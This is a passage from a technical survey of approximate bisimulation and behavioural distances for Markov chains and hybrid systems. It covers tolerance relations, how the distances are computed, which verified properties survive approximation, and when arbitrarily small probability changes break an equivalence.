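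Spork and colleagues study two ways to obtain equivalence classes. The transitive version requires R to be an equivalence relation with tolerance δ. The perturbed version requires R to become an exact bisimulation after the chain's transition probabilities are changed, where the absolute changes at each state add up to at most δ. The probability of moving from a state to any set of states in one step then changes by at most δ/2.

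The perturbed version is stricter. Suppose three states enter three other classes with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Any two of these distributions differ by at most 0.1 on every set, so the transitive version can merge all three states with δ = 0.1. The perturbed version requires a single distribution within 0.05 of each. The closest candidate, which gives every class probability 1/3, is about 0.067 from each, so the perturbed version cannot merge the three states. If every class has a distribution that is close enough to those of its states, that distribution can serve as the transition probabilities of the merged state.

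Both versions lack a property that engineers would probably assume they have. Consider coins with heads probabilities 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and let δ = 0.01. State s moves with equal probability to one of two identical 0.50 coins, and state t moves with equal probability to the 0.49 coin or the 0.51 coin. The 0.49 coin can share a class with one 0.50 coin, and the 0.51 coin can share a class with the other. Then s and t enter each class with probability 0.5, so they are equivalent.

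Merging the two identical coins before making the comparison does not change how s behaves. But the single 0.50 coin can share a class with only one of t's coins, because 0.49 and 0.51 are too far apart to be in the same class. State s enters that class with probability 1 and t with probability 0.5, so the two states are no longer equivalent with δ = 0.01, and the smallest δ that makes them equivalent is 0.02.

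This example, adapted from Spork and colleagues, also shows that tolerances no longer add. The merged chain is at tolerance 0 from the original, and the original is at tolerance 0.01 from the chain that starts at t, yet relating the merged chain to the chain that starts at t requires 0.02. A largest relation does not always exist either, because a coin halfway between two others may be grouped with either of them but not both.

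The perturbed sense can also require a much larger tolerance than the original. For every positive δ up to 1/4, Spork and colleagues construct two chains that are related with tolerance δ in the original sense but not with tolerance 1/4 in the perturbed sense. Even among chains with identical graphs, for every n there are pairs that need a tolerance at least n times as large in the perturbed sense.

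Deciding whether two chains are equivalent within a given tolerance is NP-complete in both versions, and no known algorithm always solves it in polynomial time. Checking a proposed partition takes polynomial time in both versions, so a practical approach is to propose one with a heuristic and then check it. For the perturbed version, the check uses linear programming to find the central distributions or show that there are none.

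Two further versions help when models use steps of different lengths. The weak version ignores steps that do not change the label, and the branching version ignores steps that do not change the class. Both need a tolerance of 1 for the looping example, because t eventually leaves with probability 1 and s never does. The branching version is an equivalence, while in the weak version tolerances add when comparisons are chained. Deciding the branching version is NP-complete, and the complexity of deciding the weak version is open.

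Sometimes an engineer knows which transitions are possible but has no reliable probabilities for them. For this case, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, consider all ways of assigning probabilities to the existing transitions. Two states can safely be merged if they are equivalent under every assignment. This is a strict condition, because two different states with the same label meet it only if every successor of one is equivalent in this sense to every successor of the other. Checking it takes polynomial time, and in their experiments the check was efficient and made models smaller. Equivalence under at least one assignment is not transitive, so it does not divide the states into classes, and deciding it is NP-complete.

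### Computing the relation and the distance

For a fixed δ, the pipe network leads to an algorithm for the largest relation:

1. Start with all pairs of states that have equal labels.
2. For each remaining pair, compute the maximum flow through its network, using only pairs that still remain as connections.
3. Delete the pair if the flow is below 1 − δ.
4. Repeat until a full round deletes nothing.

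A chain with n states has at most n² pairs, so there are at most about n² rounds with n² flow problems each. If each flow problem takes about n³ steps, the total is about n⁷ steps, which matches the bound Spork and colleagues state. Doubling the number of states can then multiply the work by 128. A binary search over δ can find the least tolerance for a pair.

Deng and Du's algorithm for exact bisimilarity uses maximum flow and generates states only as needed. This often saves work when two states are not bisimilar, because the algorithm may find a difference long before it has built the whole chain.

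The simplest way to approximate d is to start with 1 for pairs with different labels and 0 for all others, then apply the defining equation repeatedly. Each minimum over couplings is a transport problem, which linear programming solves. Convergence may be slow. In the looping example with δ = 0.01, the value after k rounds is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, so reaching 0.99 takes 459 rounds. As with the branching distance, stopping early gives a value that is too small.

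One can instead compute d exactly with a single linear program. It first sets d to 0 for bisimilar pairs and to 1 for pairs with different labels. It then makes the remaining values as large as possible, subject to

$$d(s,t)\le\sum_{u,v}\omega(u,v)\,d(u,v)\quad\text{for every coupling } \omega .$$

Finitely many couplings suffice, though there may be exponentially many. The ellipsoid method can avoid listing them all because it only requires a way to find a violated inequality, which solving a transport problem provides. Chen, van Breugel and Worrell used this method in 2012 to prove that d is computable in polynomial time.

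Policy iteration first sets d to 0 for bisimilar pairs and chooses any coupling for every remaining pair with equal labels. It then solves a system of linear equations for the probability of reaching different labels. If another coupling gives a lower expected value for some pair, it switches to that coupling and solves the equations again. When no switch helps, the values are exactly d. Without the initial zeros, the procedure could stop at a solution that is not the least one. Tang and van Breugel showed in 2016 that a basic version takes exponential time in the worst case.

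*Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances for Probabilistic Automata* (2019) extends policy iteration to systems that also contain choices without fixed probabilities. The distance is then the value of a two-player game. Setting the distance for bisimilar pairs to 0 no longer guarantees that the game ends, so the method needs a more general update rule.

### Continuous time: separate tolerances for probabilities and rates

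In a continuous-time Markov chain, the system stays in each state s for a random time before it moves. The average stay is 1/E(s), where E(s) is the exit rate. The transition rate from s to a particular state is E(s) times the probability of moving to that state.

Quasi-lumpability, an older relation, sets one tolerance for differences between transition rates. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025) show in *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* that it can treat a minor change and a major one alike. In their example, raising the rate of a transition to a failure state from 10 to 11 raises the exit rate from 20 to 21 and the probability of that transition from 0.5 to 0.524, so the chain behaves almost as before. Another change lowers the probability of moving from a different state to the goal from 0.5 to 0.048. Both changes are within a quasi-lumpability tolerance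 of 1.

Spork and colleagues therefore separate the two quantities. Related states must satisfy the earlier condition on probabilities with tolerance δ, and their exit rates must satisfy

$$|\ln E(s)-\ln E(t)|\le\kappa ,$$

so that the rates differ by a factor of at most e^κ. (The paper writes ε for δ and δ for κ.) For the harmless change above, δ ≈ 0.024 and κ = ln 1.05 ≈ 0.049. The harmful one needs δ ≈ 0.45.

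The tolerance on rates is a multiplicative factor because rates have no natural scale. A 10% error is 0.1 for a rate of 1 but 10 for a rate of 100. A fixed allowance of 10 would let the smaller rate grow elevenfold. Taking logarithms turns products of these factors into sums, so the tolerances on probabilities and rates both add along a chain of related states.

To compute the largest relation, one adds the test on exit rates to the maximum-flow algorithm, and the n⁷ bound still holds. One can also turn any chain into a related one by changing only probabilities in one step and only exit rates in another, so an engineer can analyse the two kinds of error separately. But the harmless example shows that changing a single physical rate usually affects both.

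Uniformisation, a standard conversion, turns a continuous-time chain into a discrete one by giving all states the same exit rate and adding loops to the slower ones. States related with tolerances δ and κ are then related in the discrete chain with tolerance e^κ(1 + δ) − 1. For the harmless change, this formula gives 0.075, while direct calculation with a common rate of 21 gives about 0.048. The general formula is therefore somewhat conservative, but it allows results about discrete chains to be applied in continuous time.

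## Which verified properties survive the approximation

Suppose an engineer has proved a property of a model that is approximately bisimilar to the real plant. Whether the plant also has the property depends on the kind of property and on the margin by which the model satisfies it.

### Safety with a margin

If the precision is ε, every output the plant can reach lies within ε of an output the model can reach. So if all the model's reachable outputs are more than ε away from the unsafe set, the plant is safe, as Girard and Pappas point out. Suppose a tank overflows at 5 metres, and the level in the model never exceeds 4.7. With ε = 0.2, the real level never exceeds 4.9. With ε = 0.4, the upper bound on the real level is 5.1, so the proof fails, although the real tank may still be safe.

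A large enough violation also carries over. If the model can reach 5.3 and ε = 0.2, the plant can reach at least 5.1. If the model's highest level lies between 4.8 and 5.2, the comparison doesn't show whether the plant violates the property, and the engineer needs a more precise model. As in the exact case, a violation carries over only if the plant can match the model's moves.

*Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2016) also allows matching delays in the two systems to differ by up to h. The safety margin is still ε, because whether an output is safe doesn't depend on when it occurs. But h matters for deadlines. If h is 0.05 seconds and the systems go through 20 delays, the plant may finish one second later than the model.

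### How far a trajectory can shift

Many specifications require more than avoiding a fixed set. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, consider the requirement that whenever a signal drops to −10 or below, it rises to 10 or above within two time units. They plot two signals that satisfy this requirement, one comfortably and the other so narrowly that a little noise makes it fail.

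They measure this difference with the robustness degree, which is how far a trajectory can shift before the formula changes its truth value. Let ρ(x, y) be the largest gap between the trajectories x and y at any time. The robustness degree of x for a formula φ is

$$\deg_\varphi(x)=\begin{cases}\ \ \inf\{\rho(x,y): y \text{ violates } \varphi\} & \text{if } x \text{ satisfies } \varphi,\\[2pt] -\inf\{\rho(x,y): y \text{ satisfies } \varphi\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

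Suppose the degree of x is above ε and y stays within ε of x. If y violated φ, it would be one of the trajectories in the first infimum, and the degree of x would be at most ε. This is a contradiction, so y satisfies φ.

For the formula "always below 5", a trajectory with a peak of 4.7 has degree 0.3, because raising the peak by 0.3 is the smallest change that makes the formula false. The formula still holds after any shift of up to 0.2, but raising the whole trajectory by 0.4 makes it false by bringing the peak to 5.1. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) specifies that the shift must be strictly smaller than the degree. In this example, an upward shift of exactly 0.3 brings the peak to 5, where the formula fails.

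The same argument applies to whole systems. If every trajectory of the model has a degree above ε, every trajectory of the plant satisfies the formula, because each plant trajectory stays within ε of some model trajectory.

Searching through all violating trajectories is rarely practical, so Fainekos and Pappas compute a value from the structure of the formula:

- the value of "the output lies in S" is the distance from the output to the outside of S, or minus the distance to S if the output is not in S;
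- "not" changes the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger;
- "always" takes the infimum over time, and "eventually" takes the supremum.

The value the rules give is a lower bound on the robustness degree, which is how far the trajectory can shift without violating the property. For example, no trajectory violates "the output is now below 5 or not below 5", so the degree is infinite, but if the output is now 4.7, the rules give only max{0.3, −0.3} = 0.3.

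In signal temporal logic, a common language for such specifications, an atomic condition has the form h(x) ≥ 0, and software often uses h(x) as the condition's value. This value is not always the distance x can move before the condition fails. An engineer could write "x is at most 5" as 10 − 2x ≥ 0, which gives the peak of 4.7 a value of 0.6, although the peak can rise by only 0.3. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that the value of a formula is Lipschitz continuous if every h is. If each h has Lipschitz constant L, a shift of ε changes the formula's value by at most Lε, because the minimum and maximum of two numbers change by at most Lε when each number does. Here L = 2, so the value has to exceed 2ε to guarantee that the property survives.

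*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) uses a related bound for networks. It starts from one nominal trajectory and gives a lower bound on the robustness degree of every trajectory that stays within a given set around it.

Slack can also cover the time between samples, for which a symbolic model gives no guarantee. Suppose the tank's level changes by at most 1 metre per second and the sampling time is 0.1 seconds. The level is always within 0.05 metres of its value at the nearest sample. Adding this error to ε = 0.2 gives 0.25, which is within the slack of 0.3. Fainekos and Pappas give general conditions of this kind. For formulas with deadlines, their conditions also require enough samples within each time window.

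### Tightening the formula before designing a controller

An engineer can allow for the approximation error before computing a controller by giving the model a stricter formula than the plant has to satisfy. If a condition is under a negation, the engineer has to loosen it to make the whole formula stricter. For example, suppose the plant must satisfy "not (x at least 5)" and ε = 0.2. The model's formula is then "not (x at least 4.8)". Changing the inner condition to "x at least 5.2" would make the formula weaker, because it would allow x = 5.1.

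Fainekos, Girard and colleagues avoid this problem in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots* by first moving all negations inwards until they apply only to atomic conditions. "Not always p" becomes "eventually not p", and "not eventually p" becomes "always not p". A negated "until" needs another operator, "release". The engineer then shrinks by ε every region that the formula requires the robot to be in, and expands by ε every region that it requires the robot to be outside.

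In their example, a robot must visit areas 2, 3 and 4 in that order, then return to area 1 and stay there, avoiding areas 2 and 3 on the way back. The tightened formula needs two versions each of areas 2 and 3, a smaller one to visit and a larger one to avoid on the return trip.

The real robot is at most ε away from the model's robot, so it is inside the original region whenever the model's robot is inside the shrunken one, and outside the original region whenever the model's robot is outside the expanded one. Every atomic condition that holds for the model in the tightened formula therefore holds for the real robot in the original formula. The remaining operators do not include negation, so making more conditions true cannot make the formula false.

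The requirement for when the signal drops to −10 contains an implicit negation, since "if p then q" means "not p or q". With ε = 1, the model's signal must rise to 11 or above within two time units whenever it drops to −9 or below.

Tightening can make a feasible task impossible for the model. A corridor narrower than 2ε disappears when the engineer shrinks it by ε on each side. In the robot example, the model moves at a chosen velocity, while the engineer controls the real robot through forces. Fainekos and colleagues prove a precision ε of twice the model's maximum speed, in their units. A speed limit of 0.5 gives ε = 1 in a workspace about 100 units wide. Halving the speed limit halves ε, so the engineer can often restore feasibility by making the robot slower.

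Some properties, such as convergence to a point, cannot be tightened to allow for the error ε. If the model's output converges to 0, then for any r above ε it eventually stays within r − ε of 0, so the plant's output eventually stays within r of 0. The plant's output therefore converges to the ball of radius ε around 0, but perhaps not to 0 itself. The pair x′ = 0.5x + u and y′ = 0.5y + u + 0.1, which has precision 0.2, shows that this radius cannot be reduced in general. With u = 0, x converges to 0 and y to 0.2.

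Fainekos and Pappas note that their logic cannot express convergence even for a single system. The signal e⁻ᵗ converges to 0 but violates "eventually at most 0" because it is always positive. An engineer can instead require that the output eventually stays between −0.3 and 0.3. With ε = 0.2, the model must eventually stay between −0.1 and 0.1, which e⁻ᵗ does after about 2.3 time units.

### Probabilities over a fixed number of steps

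For labelled Markov chains, a tolerance δ applies to each step, so the difference between two chains can grow with the length of the run. If states s and t are related with tolerance δ, we can run the chains from s and t together, choosing each pair of moves from a coupling that keeps the states related with probability at least 1 − δ. The states then stay related for all of the first k steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵏ, and when they do, both runs show the same labels.

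Now take any property that depends only on the labels in the first k steps, and let T be the set of label sequences that satisfy it. One run can be in T and the other outside only if their labels differ somewhere. Therefore

$$|\Pr\nolimits_s(T)-\Pr\nolimits_t(T)|\ \le\ 1-(1-\delta)^k .$$

With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.096 for k = 10 and 0.634 for k = 100. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the bound by induction, including for chains with uncountably many states. They also interpret it as a guessing game. If someone secretly picks one of the two states by a fair coin toss and shows an observer the labels of a run from that state, the observer can guess the state correctly with probability at most 0.548 after 10 steps and 0.817 after 100.

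No smaller bound holds for all chains. For example, a state that loops for ever and a state that leaves its loop with probability δ at each step are related with tolerance δ. The first never leaves, while the second leaves within k steps with probability exactly 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, which equals the bound.

For a particular pair, the bound may be far too pessimistic. Suppose one printer starts printing and then ends up done or jammed with equal probability. Another enters one of two printing states with equal probability, and one state always leads to done and the other to jammed. Both printers produce the same label sequences with the same probabilities. Yet the least tolerance between them is 0.5, because the first printer's printing state leads to done with probability 0.5, while the second's lead there with probability 1 or 0.

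Bian and Abate test the bound on a weather model whose state records whether it rained today and how humid it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. They divide the humidity scale into 1,000 cells, which gives a finite model with 2,000 states and a tolerance of 0.001. In this finite model, the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three days is 0.365437, so the true value must be within 0.003 of this. An exact calculation gives 0.365845, which is about 0.0004 higher.

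In continuous time, the number of steps before a deadline is random. Spork and colleagues uniformise the chains, so that both take steps at a common rate q, and then apply the bound for k steps. The number of steps before time t follows a Poisson distribution with mean qt. Averaging the bound over this distribution gives 1 − e^(−δqt), where δ is now the tolerance between the uniformised chains. With δ = 0.001, 20 steps per hour and a deadline of five hours, the bound is about 0.095. Spork and colleagues also extend some of their results to goals with a limited budget instead of a deadline.

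### Goals without a deadline

The bound for k steps tends to 1 as k grows, and the probabilities of eventually reaching a goal can really differ by 1. Consider three states with the same label:

- s₀ loops for ever;
- s₁ loops with probability 1 − δ and otherwise moves to the goal;
- s₂ loops with probability 1 − δ and moves to the goal or to a dead end with probability δ/2 each.

Any two of these states are related with tolerance δ, however small δ is. But the probability of eventually reaching the goal is 0 from s₀, 1 from s₁ and 1/2 from s₂. Spork and colleagues give an example with the same three values.

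The relation pairs s₀ with s₁, although only one of them can reach the goal. Giving a separate label to exactly the states that cannot reach the goal fixes this. Model checkers usually identify these states anyway before they compute reachability probabilities. With the new label, s₀ is no longer related to s₁ or s₂.

The states s₁ and s₂ are still related, and their probabilities still differ by 1/2. However, they take 1/δ steps on average to leave their loops. To account for this, let N be the number of steps from s until the chain reaches either the goal or a state with the new label. If s and t are related with tolerance δ after the relabelling, then

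$$|\Pr\nolimits_s(\text{goal})-\Pr\nolimits_t(\text{goal})|\ \le\ \delta\cdot \mathbb{E}_s(N).$$

This bound also follows from the coupling. As long as the two runs stay related, they reach the goal, or lose the chance of reaching it, at the same step. Each step before N separates them with probability at most δ, so the probability that they separate is at most δ times the expected number of those steps.

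With δ = 0.001 and 10 expected steps, the probabilities differ by at most 0.01. This holds even though some runs may take far longer than 10 steps, because the expected number of steps already includes them. With 1,000 or more expected steps, the same δ gives a bound of at least 1, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

Haesaert and colleagues proved this result in work on control, and Spork and colleagues showed that it is tight. In a version of their example, state s moves to the goal with probability 0.05, to a dead end with probability 0.05, and otherwise stays. State t moves to the goal with probability 0.049, to the dead end with probability 0.051, and otherwise stays. Leaving either state takes 10 steps on average. The probability of reaching the goal is 0.5 from s and 0.49 from t, so the gap is exactly 0.01, which is 10 times the tolerance of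 0.001.

Haesaert and colleagues' result also covers more complex tasks, such as visiting one region before another, if a finite automaton can recognise success after finitely many steps. The verifier may use the expected time of either system, so computing it on the model is enough. But the new label must also be correct for the plant, which requires knowing which of the plant's transitions are possible.

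### Quantities that differ by at most d

The bisimilarity distance d counts label mismatches over the whole run, so it needs no horizon. The probability of any property of the label sequence, including "eventually p" and "infinitely often p", therefore differs by at most d, by the same argument as for k steps.

The same bound holds for the formulas with values between 0 and 1 from the previous section. Fatmi and colleagues illustrate this with the quantitative mu-calculus, in which formulas can refer to themselves. The probability of eventually reaching an orange state is the least solution V of

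$$V=\max\{\text{orange},\ \text{next}(V)\},$$

where "orange" is 1 at orange states and 0 elsewhere, and next(V) is the expected value of V after one step. In their example two states s and t are at distance 0.05, so a user who accepts an error of 0.1 can compute each formula at s only and use the result for t. This assumes that the transition probabilities are exact.

For the simulated die with the biased coin, the probability of any property of the rolls therefore differs from its value in the fair version by at most about 0.036. The expected-time bound is only slightly looser here, at about 0.037.

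The two random printers show what else d takes into account. Their label sequences have identical probabilities, but d is 0.5. A formula that separates them is

$$\text{next}\big(\max\{\text{next}(\text{done}),\ \text{next}(\text{jammed})\}\big).$$

It measures how predictable the outcome will be one step from now. Its value is 0.5 if the printer settles the outcome after it starts printing, and 1 if the outcome is already settled by then. For such systems, d is therefore too strict for an engineer who cares only about the label sequences.

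### Formulas with probability thresholds

PCTL compares probabilities with thresholds, so a small change in a probability can turn a true formula into a false one. Nested thresholds make this worse. An example is the formula "with probability at least 0.9, the next state has a chance of at least 0.8 of success within 10 steps". If that chance is 0.8 in one chain and 0.799 in another, the inner condition holds only in the first. The outer probability may then be 1 in the first chain and 0 in the second, so relaxing only the outer threshold would not help.

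Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino (2021), in *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL*, relax every threshold by the same amount. They lower a threshold where this makes the whole formula easier to satisfy and raise it where a negation reverses the effect. They also compare states over a limited number of steps instead of for ever. Suppose every "until" in the formula has the step bound n, the "until" operators are nested at most a deep, and the "next" operators at most b deep. Let

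$$\bar n=n\,a+b+1 .$$

If s satisfies the formula, and t is related to s for n̄ steps with tolerance δ, then t satisfies the formula with all thresholds relaxed by n̄δ. In the example, n = 10, a = 1 and b = 1, so n̄ = 12. With δ = 0.001, the thresholds fall from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.888 and 0.788.

They apply this to a padlock with a five-digit code. At each step, an attacker tries a random code that has not been tried before. An ideal padlock never opens, whereas the real one opens within 1,000 attempts with probability exactly 0.01. Over this horizon, the largest chance of opening at any single step is 1/99,001, and n̄ is 1,001, so the theorem gives an error of about 0.0101. A relation that had to hold forever would need a tolerance of 1, because the last remaining code is certain to work.

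Another example is a random bit generator that draws balls from an urn, starting with 1,000 balls for each bit value, and slowly becomes biased. Bartoletti and colleagues relate it to a fair generator for 100 steps with δ = 0.05. But for formulas that look about that far ahead, the error bound n̄δ is around 5, which guarantees nothing because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Over 10 steps, δ = 0.0025 is enough to relate the two generators, and the error is below 0.03.

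One argument against discounting for security properties is that late failures barely affect the distance. With a discount factor of 0.9, a padlock that always opens on the 128th attempt is at a distance of about 0.0000014 from one that never opens.

Some formulas keep their truth value without any relaxation of their thresholds. Alessandro D'Innocenzo, Alessandro Abate and Joost-Pieter Katoen introduced one such class, robust PCTL formulas, in 2012. A formula is robust if, at every state, each of its subformulas either holds even with stricter thresholds or fails even with looser ones. Related states then agree on the formula. How far the thresholds must be shifted in this test depends on the tolerance, the step bounds and the chain. If the shift is 0.02, a threshold of 0.9 causes no problem when the states have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6, but a single state with 0.91 makes the formula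 non-robust.

The result holds even for the weaker relation that tests only closed sets. The previous section's counterexample to that relation does not contradict it, because the result covers only robust formulas. The counterexample's eleven intermediate states have heads probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so any threshold on the probability of heads lies within 0.05 of one of these values. A formula that needs a slack of 0.1 is therefore not robust.

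### Conditions and losses by type of property

In the table, ε is the output tolerance, δ the probability tolerance and d the bisimilarity distance.

| Property | Condition | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Model stays more than ε from the unsafe set | Margin shrinks by up to ε |
| Temporal formula on outputs | Robustness degree above ε on every model trajectory | Degree falls by up to ε |
| Convergence to a point | Model converges to it | Plant converges only to a ball of radius ε |
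| Probability of a k-step property | Tolerance δ | Up to 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ |
| Probability of eventually reaching a goal | Tolerance δ only | Up to 1 |
| The same, with a label for states that cannot reach the goal | Tolerance δ after relabelling | Up to δ times the expected number of steps |
| Any property of the label sequence, or quantitative mu-calculus formula | Distance d | Up to d |
| PCTL formula with step bounds | Tolerance δ for n̄ steps | Every threshold relaxes by n̄δ |
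| Robust PCTL formula | Enough slack in every threshold at every state | None |

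## When an arbitrarily small change destroys the equivalence or the proof

An engineer who computes a behavioural distance from estimated probabilities needs to know that small changes in the estimates will change the distance only slightly. The bisimilarity distance d doesn't always guarantee this, because an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can move some pairs of states from distance 0 to distance 1. Arbitrarily small changes can also invalidate some safety proofs about clocks and switches.

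### A slightly biased coin at distance 1

Two processes each toss a coin forever, and the label shows each result. One coin is fair, and the other lands tails with probability 0.5 + δ. Jaeger, Mao and colleagues (2014) point out in *Continuity Properties of Distances for Markov Processes* that the distance d between the processes is 0 when δ = 0 but 1 for every δ above 0. Under any coupling, the two results differ with probability at least δ at each toss, so with probability 1 they eventually differ.

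The jump reflects a real difference between the coins. Fatmi and colleagues imagine a player who gains a point for each tails and loses one for each heads. With probability 1, the score keeps swinging between ever higher and ever lower values if the coin is fair, and grows without limit if it is biased. Unlimited growth is a property of the label sequence that has probability 1 for the biased coin and 0 for the fair one, so any distance that bounds the difference in probability for all such properties has to be 1.

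However, this only becomes apparent over a long run. If δ = 0.01, no property of the first 100 tosses differs in probability by more than about 0.08. For 10,000 tosses, the largest difference is about 0.68.

Jaeger and colleagues asked whether a better distance could avoid the jump. They wanted the distance between a chain and its approximations to tend to zero as the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones. They also wanted a small distance to guarantee a small difference in the probability of every property, with one bound for all properties. They proved that no distance does both, even for properties of finitely many steps.

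The coins show why. Suppose some distance did both, and two chains closer than some r never differed by more than 0.5 in the probability of any property. For a small enough δ, the two coins are closer than r. But by the law of large numbers, there is some n for which "at most a fraction 0.5 + δ/2 of the first n tosses are tails" is almost certain for the fair coin and almost impossible for the biased one.

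Discounting restores continuity but weakens the guarantee. The discounted version of d changes continuously with the transition probabilities, but late differences hardly affect it, so two chains can be a tiny distance apart and still differ greatly in their probability of "eventually p". Discounted sums of the differences over the first n steps behave the same way, and Banse, Abate and Jungers (2025) show that the Cantor–Kantorovich distance is such a sum.

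Another option is to give every temporal formula a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and sum the weighted differences in probability. This distance is continuous and still bounds the difference for each formula. If a formula has weight 0.001, its probability differs by at most 1,000 times the distance. But the distance depends heavily on the weights, and Jaeger and colleagues concede that it has no clear meaning unless the weights reflect how often someone will check each formula.

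### Two pairs at distance 0.05

Many pairs of states do not jump. The example in which Fatmi and colleagues put two states s and t at distance 0.05 also has a third state u, at the same distance from s. When the transition probabilities change slightly, the distance between s and t rises in proportion, while the distance between s and u jumps to 1. The following chain behaves like this:

- s and v are two blue states that loop for ever;
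- t is blue and moves to an orange state with probability 0.05 and otherwise to s;
- u is blue and moves to the orange state with probability 0.05 and otherwise to v.

Suppose v actually moves to the orange state with probability δ at each step. A run from u then reaches orange with probability 1 and a run from s never does, so their distance is 1 for every positive δ. If s has this transition instead of v, the distance between s and t only changes from 0.05 to 0.05 − δ. Once both runs are in s, they can make the same moves, whatever the probabilities at s are. Results computed at s are therefore still good approximations for t, but not for u unless the probabilities are exact.

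The states s and v are bisimilar but separate, so an error may affect one and not the other. If they represented the same physical component, any error would affect both equally and the jump would not occur. Fatmi and colleagues make the cautious assumption that every probability can change independently. Merging s and v before the analysis would hide the risk, because t and u would then have the same successors.

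### Which pairs can jump

Fatmi and colleagues introduced robust bisimilarity in 2025. Two states are robustly bisimilar if one can choose a coupling for every pair of states so that, with probability 1, the two runs reach the same state at the same time and have matching labels at every step until then.

For example, suppose one player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and another does the same with a coin whose probability of tails is 0.5 + δ. Both then move to the same final state. If δ = 0, a coupling can make all their tosses agree, so they are certain to reach the final state together, and their starting states are robustly bisimilar. For other values of δ, the distance between the starting states is δ/(0.5 + δ), which tends to zero with δ. At δ = 0.01 it is about 0.02.

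If two states are robustly bisimilar, a small change in the transition probabilities keeps the distance between them small. If the two runs are certain to meet eventually, then for some k, they meet within k steps with probability 0.999. A small enough change in the transition probabilities lowers this probability only slightly, say to 0.998. After the runs meet, they can stay together forever, so the distance is at most 0.002.

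The 2026 paper proves the converse. If two states are bisimilar but not robustly bisimilar, arbitrarily small changes can make their distance jump. The paper also shows that, for states s and t that are not bisimilar, d(s, t) is continuous exactly when some choice of couplings makes the runs from s and t meet with probability 1 − d(s, t).

No choice can make them meet with a higher probability than that. Under the best couplings, a pair of runs has three possible fates:

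- the runs show different labels at some point, which has probability d(s, t);
- they meet in the same state;
- they never meet, but move for ever among pairs of different states that are bisimilar.

Pairs with the third fate cause the jump. The proof assigns each state a different number and moves that multiple of a tiny probability to a state with another label. States then lose probability at different rates, so runs that never meet show different labels with a probability that does not vanish as the tiny probability shrinks to zero. In the chain above, the runs from s and t meet with probability 0.95, as the theorem requires, but the runs from s and u never meet.

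An arbitrarily small change can make the distance jump up but never down. Fatmi and colleagues leave the size of the jump to future work, but the argument about small changes gives one bound. If the runs can meet with probability p, a small enough change cannot raise the distance much above 1 − p. In one of their examples, the distance is 1/4, the runs meet with probability at most 1/4, and small changes raise the distance to 3/4.

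To find all the continuous pairs, their algorithm works by elimination:

1. List the pairs that are bisimilar but not robustly bisimilar.
2. Consider each unlisted pair with equal labels and a positive distance. If every optimal coupling of its next moves puts some weight on a listed pair, add it to the list.
3. Repeat until a round adds nothing. The distance is continuous for every pair that is not on the list.

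In the example, the pair (s, v) is on the list from the start. The first round adds (s, u), which moves to (s, v) with probability 0.95. To test a pair (s, t), the algorithm uses a network of pipes like the one for probability tolerances, but each pipe between two successors now has a weight equal to their distance, and listed pairs get no pipe. The tested pair stays off the list if the network can carry a flow of 1 for which the sum of flow times weight over these pipes is d(s, t). Each test and the whole algorithm take polynomial time.

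### How often this happens in benchmark models

Fatmi and colleagues built the algorithm into PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, and ran it on standard benchmarks. The first two rows of the table cover versions of a protocol that resends lost messages. Crowds is a protocol for anonymous communication.

| Model | States | Continuous pairs | Excluding distance 1 | Time for d | Time for continuity |
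|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retransmission | 89 | 34.6% | 6.5% | 17 s | 16 s |
| Retransmission | 143 | 22.9% | 4.2% | 156 s | 253 s |
| Crowds | 77 | 16.7% | 4.9% | 127 s | 8 s |
| Oscillators | 57 | 94.6% | 82.2% | 5 s | 0.002 s |

Pairs at distance 1 are always continuous, because their distance can neither rise further nor suddenly drop. The column that excludes them is therefore more informative. In the two protocols, very few of the computed distances below 1 withstand small errors. In several other models every pair is continuous, including a 147-state leader-election protocol and a 101-state model of an algorithm for finding a majority element. All these models are small because computing d uses so much memory.

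Robust bisimilarity can be computed without d, so the 2025 experiments covered much larger models. They compared ordinary merging with merging only robustly bisimilar states:

| Model | States | After ordinary merging | After robust merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds | 18,817 | 101 | 7,969 |
| Retransmission, another property | 5,192 | 16 | 2,765 |
| Set isolation | 8,196 | 19 | 27 |
| Oscillators | 6,436 | 5,148 | 5,149 |

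Robust merging must keep about 42% of the states that ordinary merging removes in the Crowds model, and 53% in the retransmission model. Much of the reduction therefore depends on exact probabilities. Robust merging is also slower, taking 49 minutes on the largest Crowds model it could handle (111,294 states), compared with 0.2 seconds for ordinary merging.

### Errors that leave the transition graph unchanged

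Some of the changes that robust bisimilarity guards against are impossible in practice. For example, a state that represents a finished run may loop for ever by design, and no measurement error could add a transition from it to a failure. In September 2026, Fatmi and colleagues introduced perturbation equivalence, which excludes such changes. It requires exact bisimilarity for every choice of probabilities on the existing transitions, but not when new transitions are added.

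The pairs of states s and t that stay equivalent under all tiny changes to the transition probabilities are exactly those that stay equivalent under changes of any size. For any finite sequence of labels, its probability from s minus its probability from t is a polynomial in the transition probabilities. A polynomial that is zero for all small changes is zero everywhere, so if tiny changes never separate the probabilities of label sequences, large ones don't either. Fatmi and colleagues prove that, for this kind of equivalence, agreement on label sequences is enough for bisimilarity.

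Their own proof is more constructive. If s has two successors with different probabilities for some label sequence, moving a little probability from one successor to the other changes the probability of the longer sequence that starts at s, but not the corresponding probability at t. Moving any amount greater than zero breaks the equality.

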